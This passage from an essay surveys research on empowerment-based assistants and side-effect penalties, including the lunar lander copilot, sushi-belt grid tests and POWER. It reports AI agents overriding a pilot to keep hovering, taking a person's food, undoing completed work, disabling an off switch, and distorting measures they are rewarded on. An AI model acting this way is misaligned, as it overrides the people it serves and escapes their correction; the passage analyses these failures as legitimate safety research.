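Garnett's example of a state that gets this wrong could be a legal version of the switch board. The state permits only heterosexual marriage but lets couples choose among many fonts and layouts for the licence. In a model that recorded fonts, the state's citizens would have many ways to marry.

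Carter tried to settle what counts as an option without asking what people care about, by measuring how far a person can physically change the world. In *The Measurement of Pure Negative Freedom*, Carter (1992) argues that measurements of purely physical freedom conflict with common sense only if we distinguish actions carelessly. Garnett reports an example from Carter's later book, in which a shopper with twenty-one brands of washing powder does not have three times the freedom of a shopper with seven. The first brand lets the shopper wash clothes, and if the others do the same job, each adds little more than the option of taking a different box off the shelf.

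Carter's proposal works for the switch board as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it, because flipping a switch moves a small lever, while entering a room moves a whole body across the floor. But suppose each switch swings an empty crane, and the person's goals are to send one of four short messages. The useless options would then change the physical world far more than the useful ones.

The argument of Taylor's apologist also holds up better than it should. Suppose a Londoner waits one minute at each of ten red lights a day. That adds up to about 61 hours a year, more than the 52 hours taken by a weekly one-hour service. Carter can answer this because he counts combinations of actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a law against an action leaves people free to perform it, but not to combine it with whatever the punishment would prevent. A ban on religion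 therefore removes every plan that combines worship with staying out of prison, and it extends to funerals, schools and the building of churches. Red lights remove some plans too, such as leaving home at a quarter to nine and arriving by nine. A full tally might favour London, but nobody needs it to know which country restricted its people more, and few would change their minds if it came out the other way.

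Garnett describes Matthew Kramer's objection to counting combinations, which is that washing clothes with one brand of powder and washing them with another are different combinations, so the option of having clean clothes is counted twice. Carter accepted that his formula was at fault. Garnett adds that physical effects can't capture all the variety that matters. A restaurant offering fifty kinds of wine gives its guests more variety than one offering fifty bottles of merlot, although drinking any of them has much the same physical effect.

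The economist Robert Sugden objected to the choice of physics and asked why a biologist's or an artist's way of describing change should count for less. In an interview with Costella (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Carter answers that a measure can be free of ethical terms even though we have ethical reasons for choosing it. This is a fair defence of Carter, whose aim was to say how much freedom people have. It does not help anyone who hoped to use empowerment without ethical reasons, since they would need those reasons to choose the measure.

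Sugden also worried that any fixed list of options works against people with unusual aims. Someone in the hub might want to make patterns with the switches. If a modeller had removed the switches as useless, the assistant would ignore the one thing that person wanted to do.

### How much an outcome reveals about a goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues respond to the switch board by bringing goals into the measurement. They define goal revelation as the mutual information between the goal a person is pursuing and the history that results. Write G for the goal and ξ for the history. Then

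goal revelation = H(G) − H(G | ξ).

Suppose an observer knows how the person would act on each goal but not which goal the person has. The observer thinks the four rooms are equally likely, so the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If the doors work, the person walks into the room they want and the observer's uncertainty disappears, so goal revelation is 2 bits. If the doors are locked, the person tries one, nothing in the state changes, and the observer learns nothing. Goal revelation is then zero, although empowerment is 9 bits. The person could use the switches as a signal, for example by flipping the third switch when they want the third room. That would raise goal revelation to 2 bits at most, and the person would still be in the hub.

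Goal revelation has one quantity below it and two above:

floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

Realised influence is the information that the person's actions carry to the history when they act on whichever goal they have, so it is effective empowerment measured over the whole history. It can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over every way of choosing actions and the person's actual behaviour is one of those ways. Goal revelation can't exceed realised influence, because a goal affects the world only through what the person does. (Because of feedback, the proof needs a version of mutual information that counts only what passes forward, from actions to later states.)

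The floor runs in the other direction. If people usually get what they are after, an observer can guess the goal by looking at what happened, and will usually be right. An observer who is usually right must have learned a good deal. A result called Fano's inequality says how much. In its simplest form, with N equally likely goals of which no history satisfies more than one, it gives

floor = log2 N − h(p) − p log2(N − 1),

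where p is the average chance that the person fails to attain the goal, and h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Once failure is as common as it would be for someone guessing at random, the floor is zero. It rises with goal-attainment power, so an assistant that raises this power also raises a guaranteed minimum of goal revelation.

The floor doesn't hold in reverse, because goal revelation can be high even when a person never gets what they want. In a second example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has two goals and two buttons. Each button brings about its own goal 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time it produces a failure that looks the same whichever button they pressed. An observer learns the goal in nine cases out of ten and nothing in the tenth, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires and the person keeps pressing the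 same buttons, they get the other goal 90% of the time and never the one they want. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal from the outcome, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits.

The table gives all four cases, with every value in bits except the chance of success. The last two rows assume that the person can only press one of the two buttons, once.

| Situation | Chance of attaining the goal | Floor | Goal revelation | Realised influence | Empowerment |
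|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches free, doors locked | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Doors unlocked, switches frozen | 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 |
| Two buttons, wired correctly | 90% | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Two buttons, wires swapped | 0% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An assistant that maximised goal revelation would unlock the doors in the hub, which improves on empowerment. But it would have no reason to prefer correct wiring to swapped wiring. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this holds for any such rearrangement of goals and outcomes, so no level of goal revelation guarantees that people achieve any of their goals.

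With a keyboard or a game controller, the person would probably soon notice the swap and press the other button, so it is quite reasonable for a score to credit people with what they could do once they had learned the controls. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention earlier work by Reddy and others that relies on something similar. It adds a term to the assistant's objective on the assumption that people give more erratic commands through an interface that confuses them. But this reasoning fails for choices that people make only once, because someone who ticks the wrong box on a confusing ballot paper or consent form gets no second attempt.

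Revealing one's goals isn't part of autonomy. A man who keeps his plans to himself still runs his own life, and an assistant that rewarded behaviour that reveals goals might push people to reveal theirs. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not recommend any of these quantities as a safe objective on its own.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do suggest using goal revelation to monitor assistants already in use. They derive a second lower bound on it because real goals overlap. This bound needs only two figures from the records: how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and how many of the listed goals a typical history satisfies, intended or not. Suppose there are ten goals and a typical history satisfies two, so a goal chosen at random is met 20% of the time. If people attain the goal they pursue 90% of the time, the bound is about 1.65 bits. If they never attain it, the bound is still 0.32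 bits, because consistent failure also gives the observer information about the goal. So anyone using this bound has to check that people succeed more often than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against training an assistant on goal revelation, since a system rewarded for its own measurements will distort them.

### Fifty thousand random states

Examples built to make two measures diverge show little about how often they diverge. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore also compared them in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 states. In each state the person can take eight actions, and there are five possible outcomes, any of which could be their goal. The probability that an action leads to a given outcome is random. The person takes one step, choosing the action most likely to achieve their goal.

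The chain held in all 50,000 states, as the proof requires. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. With five equally likely goals, an observer starts with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, so most of it remained. Nearly all of that came from chance in the outcomes. A small part came from goals that shared a best action, which happened in about a third of the states.

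Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then compared which of the 50 states in each environment ranked highest on each measure. Empowerment and goal revelation had the same top-ranked state 57.8% of the time, and goal revelation and the floor did 41.8% of the time. The paper compares this to a coin flip, which somewhat understates the agreement, since picking at random from 50 states would produce a match only 2% of the time. Most of the mismatches were also close. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation had more empowerment than about 98% of the others. Across all 50 states, empowerment and goal revelation put about 88% of pairs in the same order, and empowerment and the floor about 79%.

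This gives some support for empowerment as a proxy, but the random worlds favour agreement, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge. The person might want any of the outcomes in them, so they contain nothing like the useless switches. Each goal is also one of the outcomes, and the person always picks the action most likely to achieve it, so no wires are crossed. Adding either fault can eliminate the agreement. A designer could try to reproduce these conditions by recording only the differences that people care about, but would then need to know what those are. Even without the faults, agreement fell as the worlds grew. Empowerment and goal revelation ordered about 93% of pairs alike with three outcomes and four actions, but 85% with eight outcomes and twelve actions, which is still far smaller than a kitchen or an office.

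## A lunar lander that hovers: keeping people where their options are widest

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated random worlds with no people in them. Du and colleagues had tested an empowerment assistant on people in 2020, and believed they were the first to do so successfully. Their volunteers landed a spacecraft in a video game about twice as often with its help as with a similar assistant that ignored empowerment. But when the designers gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant took over the controls and kept the spacecraft hovering.

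Their method, Assistance via Empowerment or AvE, uses reinforcement learning. A program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy that earns as much reward as it can. At each step the assistant receives

reward = task reward + weight × the person's empowerment.

The task reward covers anything the designer knows to be good whatever the person's goal, such as a robot not bumping into things. The weight sets how much task reward the assistant will give up for one more bit of empowerment. Theory does not determine the weight, so the designer has to find a good value by trial and error.

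### Moving blocks out of the way

Du and colleagues first simulated a person on a grid, hemmed in by blocks too heavy for them to move, who tried to walk straight to a goal square. The assistant could see the person and the blocks but not the goal, and could move a block to any free square next to it. The rival method was goal inference, which keeps a list of squares the person might be heading for and updates the probability of each as the person moves. They ran 100 trials of each arrangement with randomly placed goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not arrived after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

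| Assistant | Person trapped in the centre | Person trapped in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (1.9) | 100% (4.1) |
| Infers the goal from two squares, one of them right | 100% (2.6) | 100% (4.4) |
| Infers the goal from two squares, both wrong | 55% (3.3) | 92% (4.5) |
| Infers the goal from all the squares | 50% (2.3) | 90% (4.4) |
| Raises empowerment | 100% (4.8) | 100% (5.2) |

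Goal inference failed when the assistant guessed wrongly and moved a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue, and neither moved until time ran out. An assistant that raises empowerment would move that block, because the block takes up a square the person could otherwise reach. But in the centre, the person needed nearly twice as many steps with this assistant as with one that inferred the goal from a list of two squares that included the right one. Du and colleagues accept that goal inference is the better method when the list is short and includes the goal.

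A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues remarked that in both experiments, being able to reach more states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. This is true in the grid, where the goal is always a square that the person can walk off again, so nobody has to give up options to get what they want. In the lander game it is true only until the last moment, because landing ends the flight.

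### Ten random flights

On the grid, the assistant estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and counting the different results. This is too slow for a game that someone is playing live, so Du and colleagues used a proxy for empowerment in the lander game. From the lander's current state, the program simulates ten short flights with random commands and calculates the variance of the final positions, which is high when the flights end far apart.

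Higher variance can come with lower empowerment. Suppose one machine lets you choose only between the two ends of a street, 10 houses to the left or 10 to the right, while another lets you choose any of the 21 houses from one end to the other. If you choose at random, the variance of your position is 100 with the first machine and about 37 with the second. But your empowerment is 1 bit with the first and 4.39 bits with the second.

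The proxy also rewards outcomes that vary by chance, which empowerment itself does not. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues gave the example of a wheelchair that uses the proxy. Crossing a road through traffic has many possible outcomes, while using a pedestrian crossing nearly always leads to the other side, so the proxy could favour crossing through traffic. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy assumes the same amount of randomness everywhere. On the grid it still did nearly as well as the direct estimate, with a success rate of 99% against 100%, though the person took longer to arrive. The lander study therefore tests an objective inspired by empowerment, and is weaker evidence about empowerment itself.

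### Twenty volunteers and two copilots

In the game Lunar Lander, the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two randomly placed flags. Most people find this very hard. The assistant is a copilot that receives the player's commands and can replace them. This design comes from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). Its copilot rules out actions that it expects to turn out much worse than the best one, then picks the remaining action closest to what the player asked for.

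Du and colleagues' copilot cannot see the flags, but it remembers the player's last 20 commands, and its task reward depends on landing in the right place. It can therefore learn to infer where the player is heading. As a reviewer pointed out, this means the study tests a mixture of goal inference and empowerment.

In tests with simulated pilots, empowerment weights from 0.00001 to 10 were tried, and 0.001 gave the best results. With a copilot trained at that weight, a pilot that chose a wrong command 30% of the time landed successfully in 30.7% of games, compared with 11.6% alone and 8.5% with a copilot trained without the empowerment term. The two copilots did about equally well with a pilot that tended to repeat its last command.

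Twenty volunteers then practised for 25 games and played 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. Half the sessions used the copilots in the opposite order, so that practice would not favour either one. The volunteers landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

They also rated seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). "I had sufficient control over the lander's movement" averaged 4.7 for the empowerment copilot and 3.6 for the other. The statement that the copilot often overrode useful controls averaged 4.5 for the empowerment copilot and 5.35 for the other. Both results favour the empowerment copilot, but testing seven statements makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance. After the standard correction, which multiplies each p-value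 by seven, neither difference was significant (p = 0.175 and 0.371). The only significant difference was on the statement that the copilot made parts of the task easier (p = 0.007).

The volunteers landed more often and may have felt more in control. Du and colleagues make a stronger claim in the abstract in the conference proceedings, that the objective "increases the person's autonomy". The survey gives little support for that claim. Volunteers rated even the empowerment copilot above the midpoint for overriding useful controls, and their comments suggest that it stabilised the lander partly by giving them less control of the side thrusters. They also compared the two copilots only with each other, so we can't tell from the study whether either copilot left people with more control than flying alone.

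### Why the copilot hovers

Du and colleagues found that a higher weight made the copilot focus more on keeping the lander stable, and that too high a weight tended to make it override the pilot and only hover. They do not report landing rates at these weights, so it is unclear how quickly the problem grows as the weight rises. A reviewer of the paper had predicted the hovering from the formula. More of the simulated flights end at the same spot when the lander is close to the ground, so the variance falls as it descends.

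Copilots without an empowerment term can also keep a lander in the air. The 12 people who flew with the copilot built by Reddy and colleagues found that it stabilised too much and descended too slowly. Its task reward penalised speed and tilt. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, tested a copilot that nudges every command towards what an expert would do. Time ran out in 13.8% of its games, which never happened when people flew alone. A copilot that is uncertain where to land and rewarded for safety may well delay landing. An empowerment term adds a direct reward for staying in the air.

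A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the empowerment bonus for hovering is. Suppose that landing earns a single reward of 1 and leaves the pilot with 0 bits from then on, while hovering keeps six positions within reach, which is log2 6 ≈ 2.58 bits at every step. Future rewards shrink by 1% per step (a discount of 0.99), and there is no time limit. A single reward of 1 is then worth the same as 0.01 at every step forever, because 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1. Hovering earns 2.58 times the weight on empowerment at every step, so it beats landing once the weight exceeds 0.01 ÷ 2.58, or about 0.004. The comparison is the same at every later step, so a copilot with a weight above this threshold never lands.

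(The threshold happens to be close to the best weight in the study, 0.001, but that weight multiplies a variance and this one multiplies bits.)

The problem gets worse when the pilot wants to land. If the copilot leaves the descent open, the pilot can reach seven results instead of six, and the score for that step rises to 2.81 bits. But the pilot will then land, and every later step will score 0. The copilot gets the highest total score by closing off the descent, because this kind of option-value objective rewards an option only while nobody uses it.

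Some of the bad behaviour in the real experiment may come from the proxy, which measures how widely the lander could travel, regardless of who is steering. The copilot can therefore earn the bonus while ignoring the pilot completely. A true measure of the pilot's influence would fall to zero if none of their commands had any effect. An assistant that maximised that measure would fail more mildly, letting the pilot fly to any of the six positions but still preventing them from landing, which is what they set out to do.

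### Posts, places and savings

The same arithmetic applies to anyone who wants to leave a situation with many options. Imagine a civil servant in a capital city who could move to any of sixteen good posts next month, which gives her 4 bits. She wants to go home and run the family orchard, where she would have two options, or 1 bit. If going home gives her a single reward of 1 and the discount is 0.99 a month, an assistant with a weight on empowerment above about 0.0033 scores higher by keeping her in the city. An assistant that maximized only empowerment would keep her there however much she valued the orchard.

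Unlike Raz's woman on the island, whose hiding places were all bad, she has sixteen worthwhile posts to choose from, so she easily meets the condition of worthwhile options. The assistant undermines government over time, because it works against a decision she has already made, and it also undermines independence if it does so by steering her.

How much damage it could do depends on what it controls. A copilot that controls the engines can prevent a landing. A program that recommends jobs can only put the wrong ones at the top of the list, and she can ignore it. An assistant that handles her letters, applications and bookings falls somewhere in between.

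Similarly, suppose someone with £20,000 in savings wants to spend £8,000 on a long journey. If the number of things they could do grows in proportion to their money, the journey reduces their empowerment by log2(20,000 ÷ 12,000), or about 0.74 bits, in every later month. An assistant that maximises empowerment will advise against it, and will give the same advice next year. Spending often converts one kind of influence into another, as when a dinner keeps up a friendship or a journey teaches a language, and a defender of empowerment can point to this. But the assistant would then approve of the dinner for the sake of the contacts, and would not help someone who would rather eat an expensive meal alone.

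### Looking further ahead

One response is that the hovering copilot does not look far enough ahead. Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) proposes human empowerment as a goal for advanced AI. Cannell argues that people with different ultimate goals need much the same things to reach them, such as health, wealth and knowledge. The further ahead they plan, the more early steps their best plans share. An assistant that empowers people over a long enough horizon would therefore take those steps on their behalf without knowing their goals.

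*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) supports this approach with a 2019 theorem by Turner and others. The theorem compares two actions that lead to separate sets of future states. If one set contains a copy of the other plus additional states, then under most ways of assigning rewards to states, the action that leads to the larger set is more likely to be the best. "Most" here refers to a count of possible goals. As with Kreps's menus, this is a good reason to keep options open for someone we know nothing about, but a poor reason to overrule a pilot who is plainly trying to land, because that pilot's one goal lies in the smaller set.

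Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested the idea, but only with simulated agents. Their assistant acted to increase the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. In one scenario, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end tunnel. According to Cannell's summary, an assistant with a short horizon blocked the leader because the tunnel offered few places to go, while one with a longer horizon stepped aside.

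This is evidence for Cannell's view, and it matters that the leader could walk out of the tunnel again. Over enough steps, an agent inside the tunnel can reach nearly as many squares as one outside, so it loses almost no options by going in. Over a long horizon, losses that a person can undo count for little, while permanent losses count for more because they last through more of the steps that the assistant adds up. In the toy calculation, raising the discount to 0.999 makes the copilot count later steps more heavily and lowers the weight at which it starts to hover from 0.004 to 0.0004.

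Cannell's argument does better if the toy model becomes more realistic. Suppose the lander has fuel for 100 steps and a descent takes 20. A copilot that looks ten steps ahead will not notice the danger until it is too late to land. One that looks 50 steps ahead will land in time, provided there is something to do on the ground, such as walking to either of two places, which scores 1 bit a step. But it will land as late as it can, because every step in the air scores 2.58 bits. If the ground offered more options than the air, the copilot would land at once at whichever site offered the most, which might be a well-stocked base when the pilot wanted to study a bare crater. So a long horizon can prevent the crash and even the hovering, but the copilot still chooses the destination by the options available there.

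Stephen Zhao, in a reply to Cannell, argues that no cutoff is right. A short one makes the assistant myopic, while a long one yields an assistant that "always gets you to hoard more money" and never lets you spend it. A fixed cutoff in between creates odd cases around the cutoff date, and one that adapts to the situation would be hard to build. Another commenter on Cannell's essay adds that such an assistant would want people to want to save. The commenter also asks how the formula distinguishes between an assistant that earns money on Monday and hands it over on Tuesday and one that spends Monday brainwashing the person into pursuing money more effectively, since either way the person can do more from Tuesday on.

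Cannell answers that a highly capable system would find it easier to make the money itself than to remake the person. This may well be true, but it protects people's motives only while changing them is the harder option. He grants that a long view favours saving over spending. He suggests matching the assistant's discount rate to the person's, while warning that too much discounting would break the convergence he relies on. For short-term matters, he would use a learned model of human values. Both measures require the assistant to learn about the person, which AvE set out to avoid. They also leave long-term matters, such as going home to an orchard, to empowerment. Cannell expects the values that depart furthest from empowerment to be the most likely to change in the long run. Self-government would leave any such change to the people who hold those values.

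The two also disagree about the weight. Zhao concludes from the hovering lander that empowerment is not safe to maximise, and rejects the view that the hovering was a tuning error because a weight of 0.001 worked. The tuning worked because the designers could count landings at each weight and pick the best one. Nobody has such a count for a career or a retirement. The right weight also differs between people. In the toy calculation, it doubles if landing is worth 2 to the pilot instead of 1. To set it, the assistant would have to know how much the person wants to land.

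### Tests since 2020

Later work has mostly used simulated users, according to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) criticises the variance proxy as hard to scale up and not certain to help people reach their goals. It guarantees that its own objective, effective empowerment, serves people's rewards, but only over long horizons and assuming their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. In a study of real users, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* found that 18 people preferred an empowerment-trained language model to a strong alternative 78% of the time. No one seems to have repeated the lander study with volunteers at several weights, so the evidence for the hovering still comes from its designers' observations.

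In the closest later experiment, McMahan and colleagues had eight people play a version of Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. Their copilot, called IDA, intervenes only when its own action is better than the pilot's for every possible goal. It might stop the lander from tipping over, since that is bad wherever the pilot is going. It would not hold the lander above the pilot's chosen site, because hovering there is worse for at least one goal. People landed at the right place 14% of the time alone, 68% with a constant copilot that adjusted every command, and 92% with IDA. Time ran out in 13.8% of games with the constant copilot and 0.1% with IDA. Crashes were more common with IDA than with the constant copilot, at 8.2% against 3.6%, but people flying alone crashed 86% of the time.

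The pilots rated IDA about as high for autonomy as flying by themselves, and higher than the constant copilot. They were asked how much they believed their inputs had affected the lander's path, which is closer to empowerment than to self-government. IDA also needs more information than AvE was meant to need, because it relies on an expert program that has learned how good each action is for each goal. It can work without the true list of goals. In a separate test with a simulated robot arm, it worked nearly as well with made-up targets. But the designers still have to decide what sort of thing a goal is.

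## A sushi dish taken off the belt: objectives that penalise lost options

Du and colleagues wanted an assistant to add to a person's options. Around the same time, AI safety researchers had the more modest aim of stopping a machine from destroying options while it did some other job. A robot that earns points for carrying a box across a room quickly will knock over a vase in its path, because its reward doesn't account for vases. No designer can list everything a robot should leave alone, so in several papers from 2018 onwards, researchers looked for a general penalty on needless change.

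Some of these penalties led a robot to take food away from a person. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a small grid modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. After each of the robot's moves, the belt carries a dish one square along, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as quickly whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt on the way, so the task gives it no reason to interfere.

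### How a meal becomes a loss

At each step the robot receives

reward = task reward − weight × change from a baseline.

The baseline is a state to compare the present one with. The designer has to choose it, and also has to choose how to measure the change. The measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, relative reachability, starts from how easily the robot could get from one state to another. In the simplest version this is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives a lower figure the more steps the journey takes.) Then

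relative reachability penalty = the average, over all states, of the reachability lost since the baseline,

where a state that has become easier to reach counts as zero.

In a simple model, the dish is either uneaten or eaten. While it is uneaten, the robot can let the person eat it by leaving it on the belt, or keep it uneaten by moving it aside. Once it is eaten, only the eaten state is reachable. If the baseline is the starting state, the meal makes one of the two states unreachable, and the penalty is (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Moving the dish aside keeps both states reachable, so the penalty is 0. The robot therefore does better by keeping the person from eating.

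Comparing the present with the starting state penalises the robot for changes it did not cause. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out that this would penalise a robot even for the moving hands of a clock. An inaction baseline instead compares the present with the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing from the start. The person would have eaten the dish in that world too, so the robot receives no penalty for the meal. A stepwise inaction baseline, which uses the state that would have resulted if the robot had skipped only its latest move, gives the same result here.

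Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines with three measures of change. Besides relative reachability, they tried unreachability, which is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state itself, and attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues.

| Measure of change | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
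| Relative reachability | Takes the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Attainable utility | Takes the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |

On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 means taking the dish, a robot with no penalty scored 0.8. The two combinations that failed scored 0, so they were worse than no penalty. Unreachability passed only because the robot could not get back to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and made no difference. In another test, a robot with the same penalty pushed a box permanently into a corner, because the measure gave every irreversible push the same penalty.

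*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recasts the idea as a bonus for being able to carry out whatever task might come next. In its version of the restaurant, the robot has to make a detour to reach the dish. The robot made the detour and interfered every time without a baseline, but never did with an inaction baseline. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the robot interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

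They also work out how little it takes to produce interference, using an example with two states that fits the dish well. The robot keeps the dish uneaten if

chance that the next task needs it uneaten > (1 − discount) × chance that the next task needs it eaten.

With a discount of 0.99, the robot interferes unless the next task is at least a hundred times more likely to need the dish eaten than uneaten. The experiments treat every state as an equally likely goal, which puts the ratio far below a hundred.

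### What counts as doing nothing

The inaction baseline is flawed too, because it can lead a robot to undo its own work. In another of the 2018 tests, the robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase still differs from the baseline and the robot keeps losing points. Under most versions of the penalty, the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. An assistant built this way might help someone cancel an unwanted subscription and later sign them up again.

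The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting because it penalises each act once, when the robot performs it. It also allows for how people respond. Suppose a robot unlocks a gate and a person walks out. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the robot keeps being penalised for the person's leaving, because the world still differs from one in which the person is inside. The stepwise baseline takes the walk as given. Turner and colleagues say they chose it partly to allow for such responses, and it is the better of the two baselines for someone running their own life.

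But it also fails to discourage delayed harm from the robot's earlier actions. In an example from the 2020 paper, a robot opens a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the broken vase counts as what would happen anyway, so the robot has no reason to go back and close the door. Penalising the predicted breakage when the robot opens the door doesn't help, because the penalty is the same whether or not the robot then closes it. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues now recommend comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start.

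### Whose options

Relative reachability counts the states the robot can reach, whereas attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, measures the robot's ability to earn rewards. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, which can be random numbers attached to states. For each one, the robot compares the most it could earn after the action it is considering with the most it could earn after doing nothing. It adds up the absolute differences, divides by the sum of the do-nothing totals, multiplies by a weight, and subtracts the result from the task reward. Five random reward functions were enough to prevent damage in a small grid. Among the variants tested, only the one with a starting-state baseline interfered, by stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

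The penalty counts gains as well as losses to discourage the robot from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, a robot that escapes shutdown has gained abilities, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. In the experiments, versions that penalised only losses did disable the switch. However, a penalty on gains can also discourage welcome changes, as Krakovna and colleagues note.

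Because both penalties measure the robot's own options, they can miss what happens to a person's. If a robot locks all eight doors in the hall and keeps the key, it can still bring about every state it could before, by unlocking them. The simplest form of relative reachability therefore does not penalise the robot, but the person's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 0 for as long as the doors stay locked. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* criticises these methods in general for taking the agent's perspective and not measuring what humans can do.

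*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the source of the theorem that Franzmeyer and colleagues rely on, defines a third measure, POWER. A state's POWER is the most reward per step that an agent could get from then on, excluding the reward for its current state, averaged over a large range of possible reward functions. If each state's reward is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. A hall leading to eight rooms, each of them final, has a POWER of 8/9, the same 0.89 that the best of eight options was worth to an assistant that didn't know the chooser's tastes.

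Franzmeyer and colleagues instead measure the options of another agent, the leader. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might be in after a given number of steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of that later state, and immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next move. In one test, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it. The leader did about as well with a helper rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice as with a helper trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for immediate choice protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward did.

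| Measure | Whose options | Use made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | The robot's | Preserves them, by penalising losses |
| Attainable utility preservation | The robot's | Preserves them, by penalising losses and gains |
| POWER | Those of any agent under study | Predicts that most goals favour keeping options open |
| Choice | Another agent's | Expands them, by rewarding increases |

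### The approach in 2025 and 2026

These papers are five to eight years old, and nearly all their experiments used small grids. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) explains that the penalties have been hard to use elsewhere because they require the system to observe the state of its world, and an agent in an open-ended setting sees only part of it.

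Recent work mostly borrows single components. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline in an agent designed to be altruistic. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the comparison with doing nothing but lets any scoring function replace the extra rewards. It adjusts the penalty's weight while the system runs to keep the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes within a guaranteed limit. This could let the method work outside grid environments, though someone must still specify which outcomes are undesirable. *HarvestBench* (2026), which places itself in the same tradition, tests whether language-model agents will give something up to avoid killing animals.

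Two works focus on the people an agent affects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) repeats the criticism that the older methods protect the agent's own options, and gives a limit on harm to the person receiving care priority over the agent's task. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures a bystander's loss of empowerment by subtracting their empowerment alongside the trained assistant from their empowerment alongside a baseline assistant, such as one that acts at random. In simulated grids where the assistant served someone else, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the conditions.

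Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising a drop in the robot's own empowerment below a baseline. They objected that this would miss some side effects, because empowerment can stay the same while one reachable state replaces another. The objection also applies to a bystander's empowerment. If an assistant closes eight rooms to a person and opens eight others, the person has 3 bits of empowerment before and after, so the difference is zero even if one of the closed rooms was the person's own.

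### Eating the dish

Eating the dish uses up the option of eating it. In the two-state model, a person who can eat now or wait has a POWER of 2/3, and a person who has eaten has 1/2. Changing the possible rewards would not reverse this order, because the person who has yet to choose can still eat. The two tie if no possible reward favours leaving the dish uneaten. The order can reverse only if the meal opens up something new, such as the strength for an afternoon's walk. An objective that penalises lower POWER therefore penalises any choice that closes more options than it opens.

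Counting the person's options changes the robot's behaviour but doesn't remove the problem. An assistant that raised the diner's empowerment would gain nothing by taking the dish away, because the diner would lose the option of eating it. It might usefully bring a second dish. But it would also score well if the diner kept the first dish and never ate it, much as the copilot scored well while the lander hovered.

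An inaction baseline removes the robot's reason to interfere by comparing its effects with what would have happened anyway. In the restaurant, this means letting the person eat, which is a thin form of respect because the baseline treats the diner like any other part of the environment. The robot would also defer to a cat about to steal the dish. Nor does the baseline always give the robot a reason to leave the dish alone. In the two-state model, a robot that takes the dish and could give it back can reach more states than if the person had eaten, so a penalty on losses alone is zero. The versions tested in 2018 did leave the dish alone, but the formula doesn't ensure this in general.

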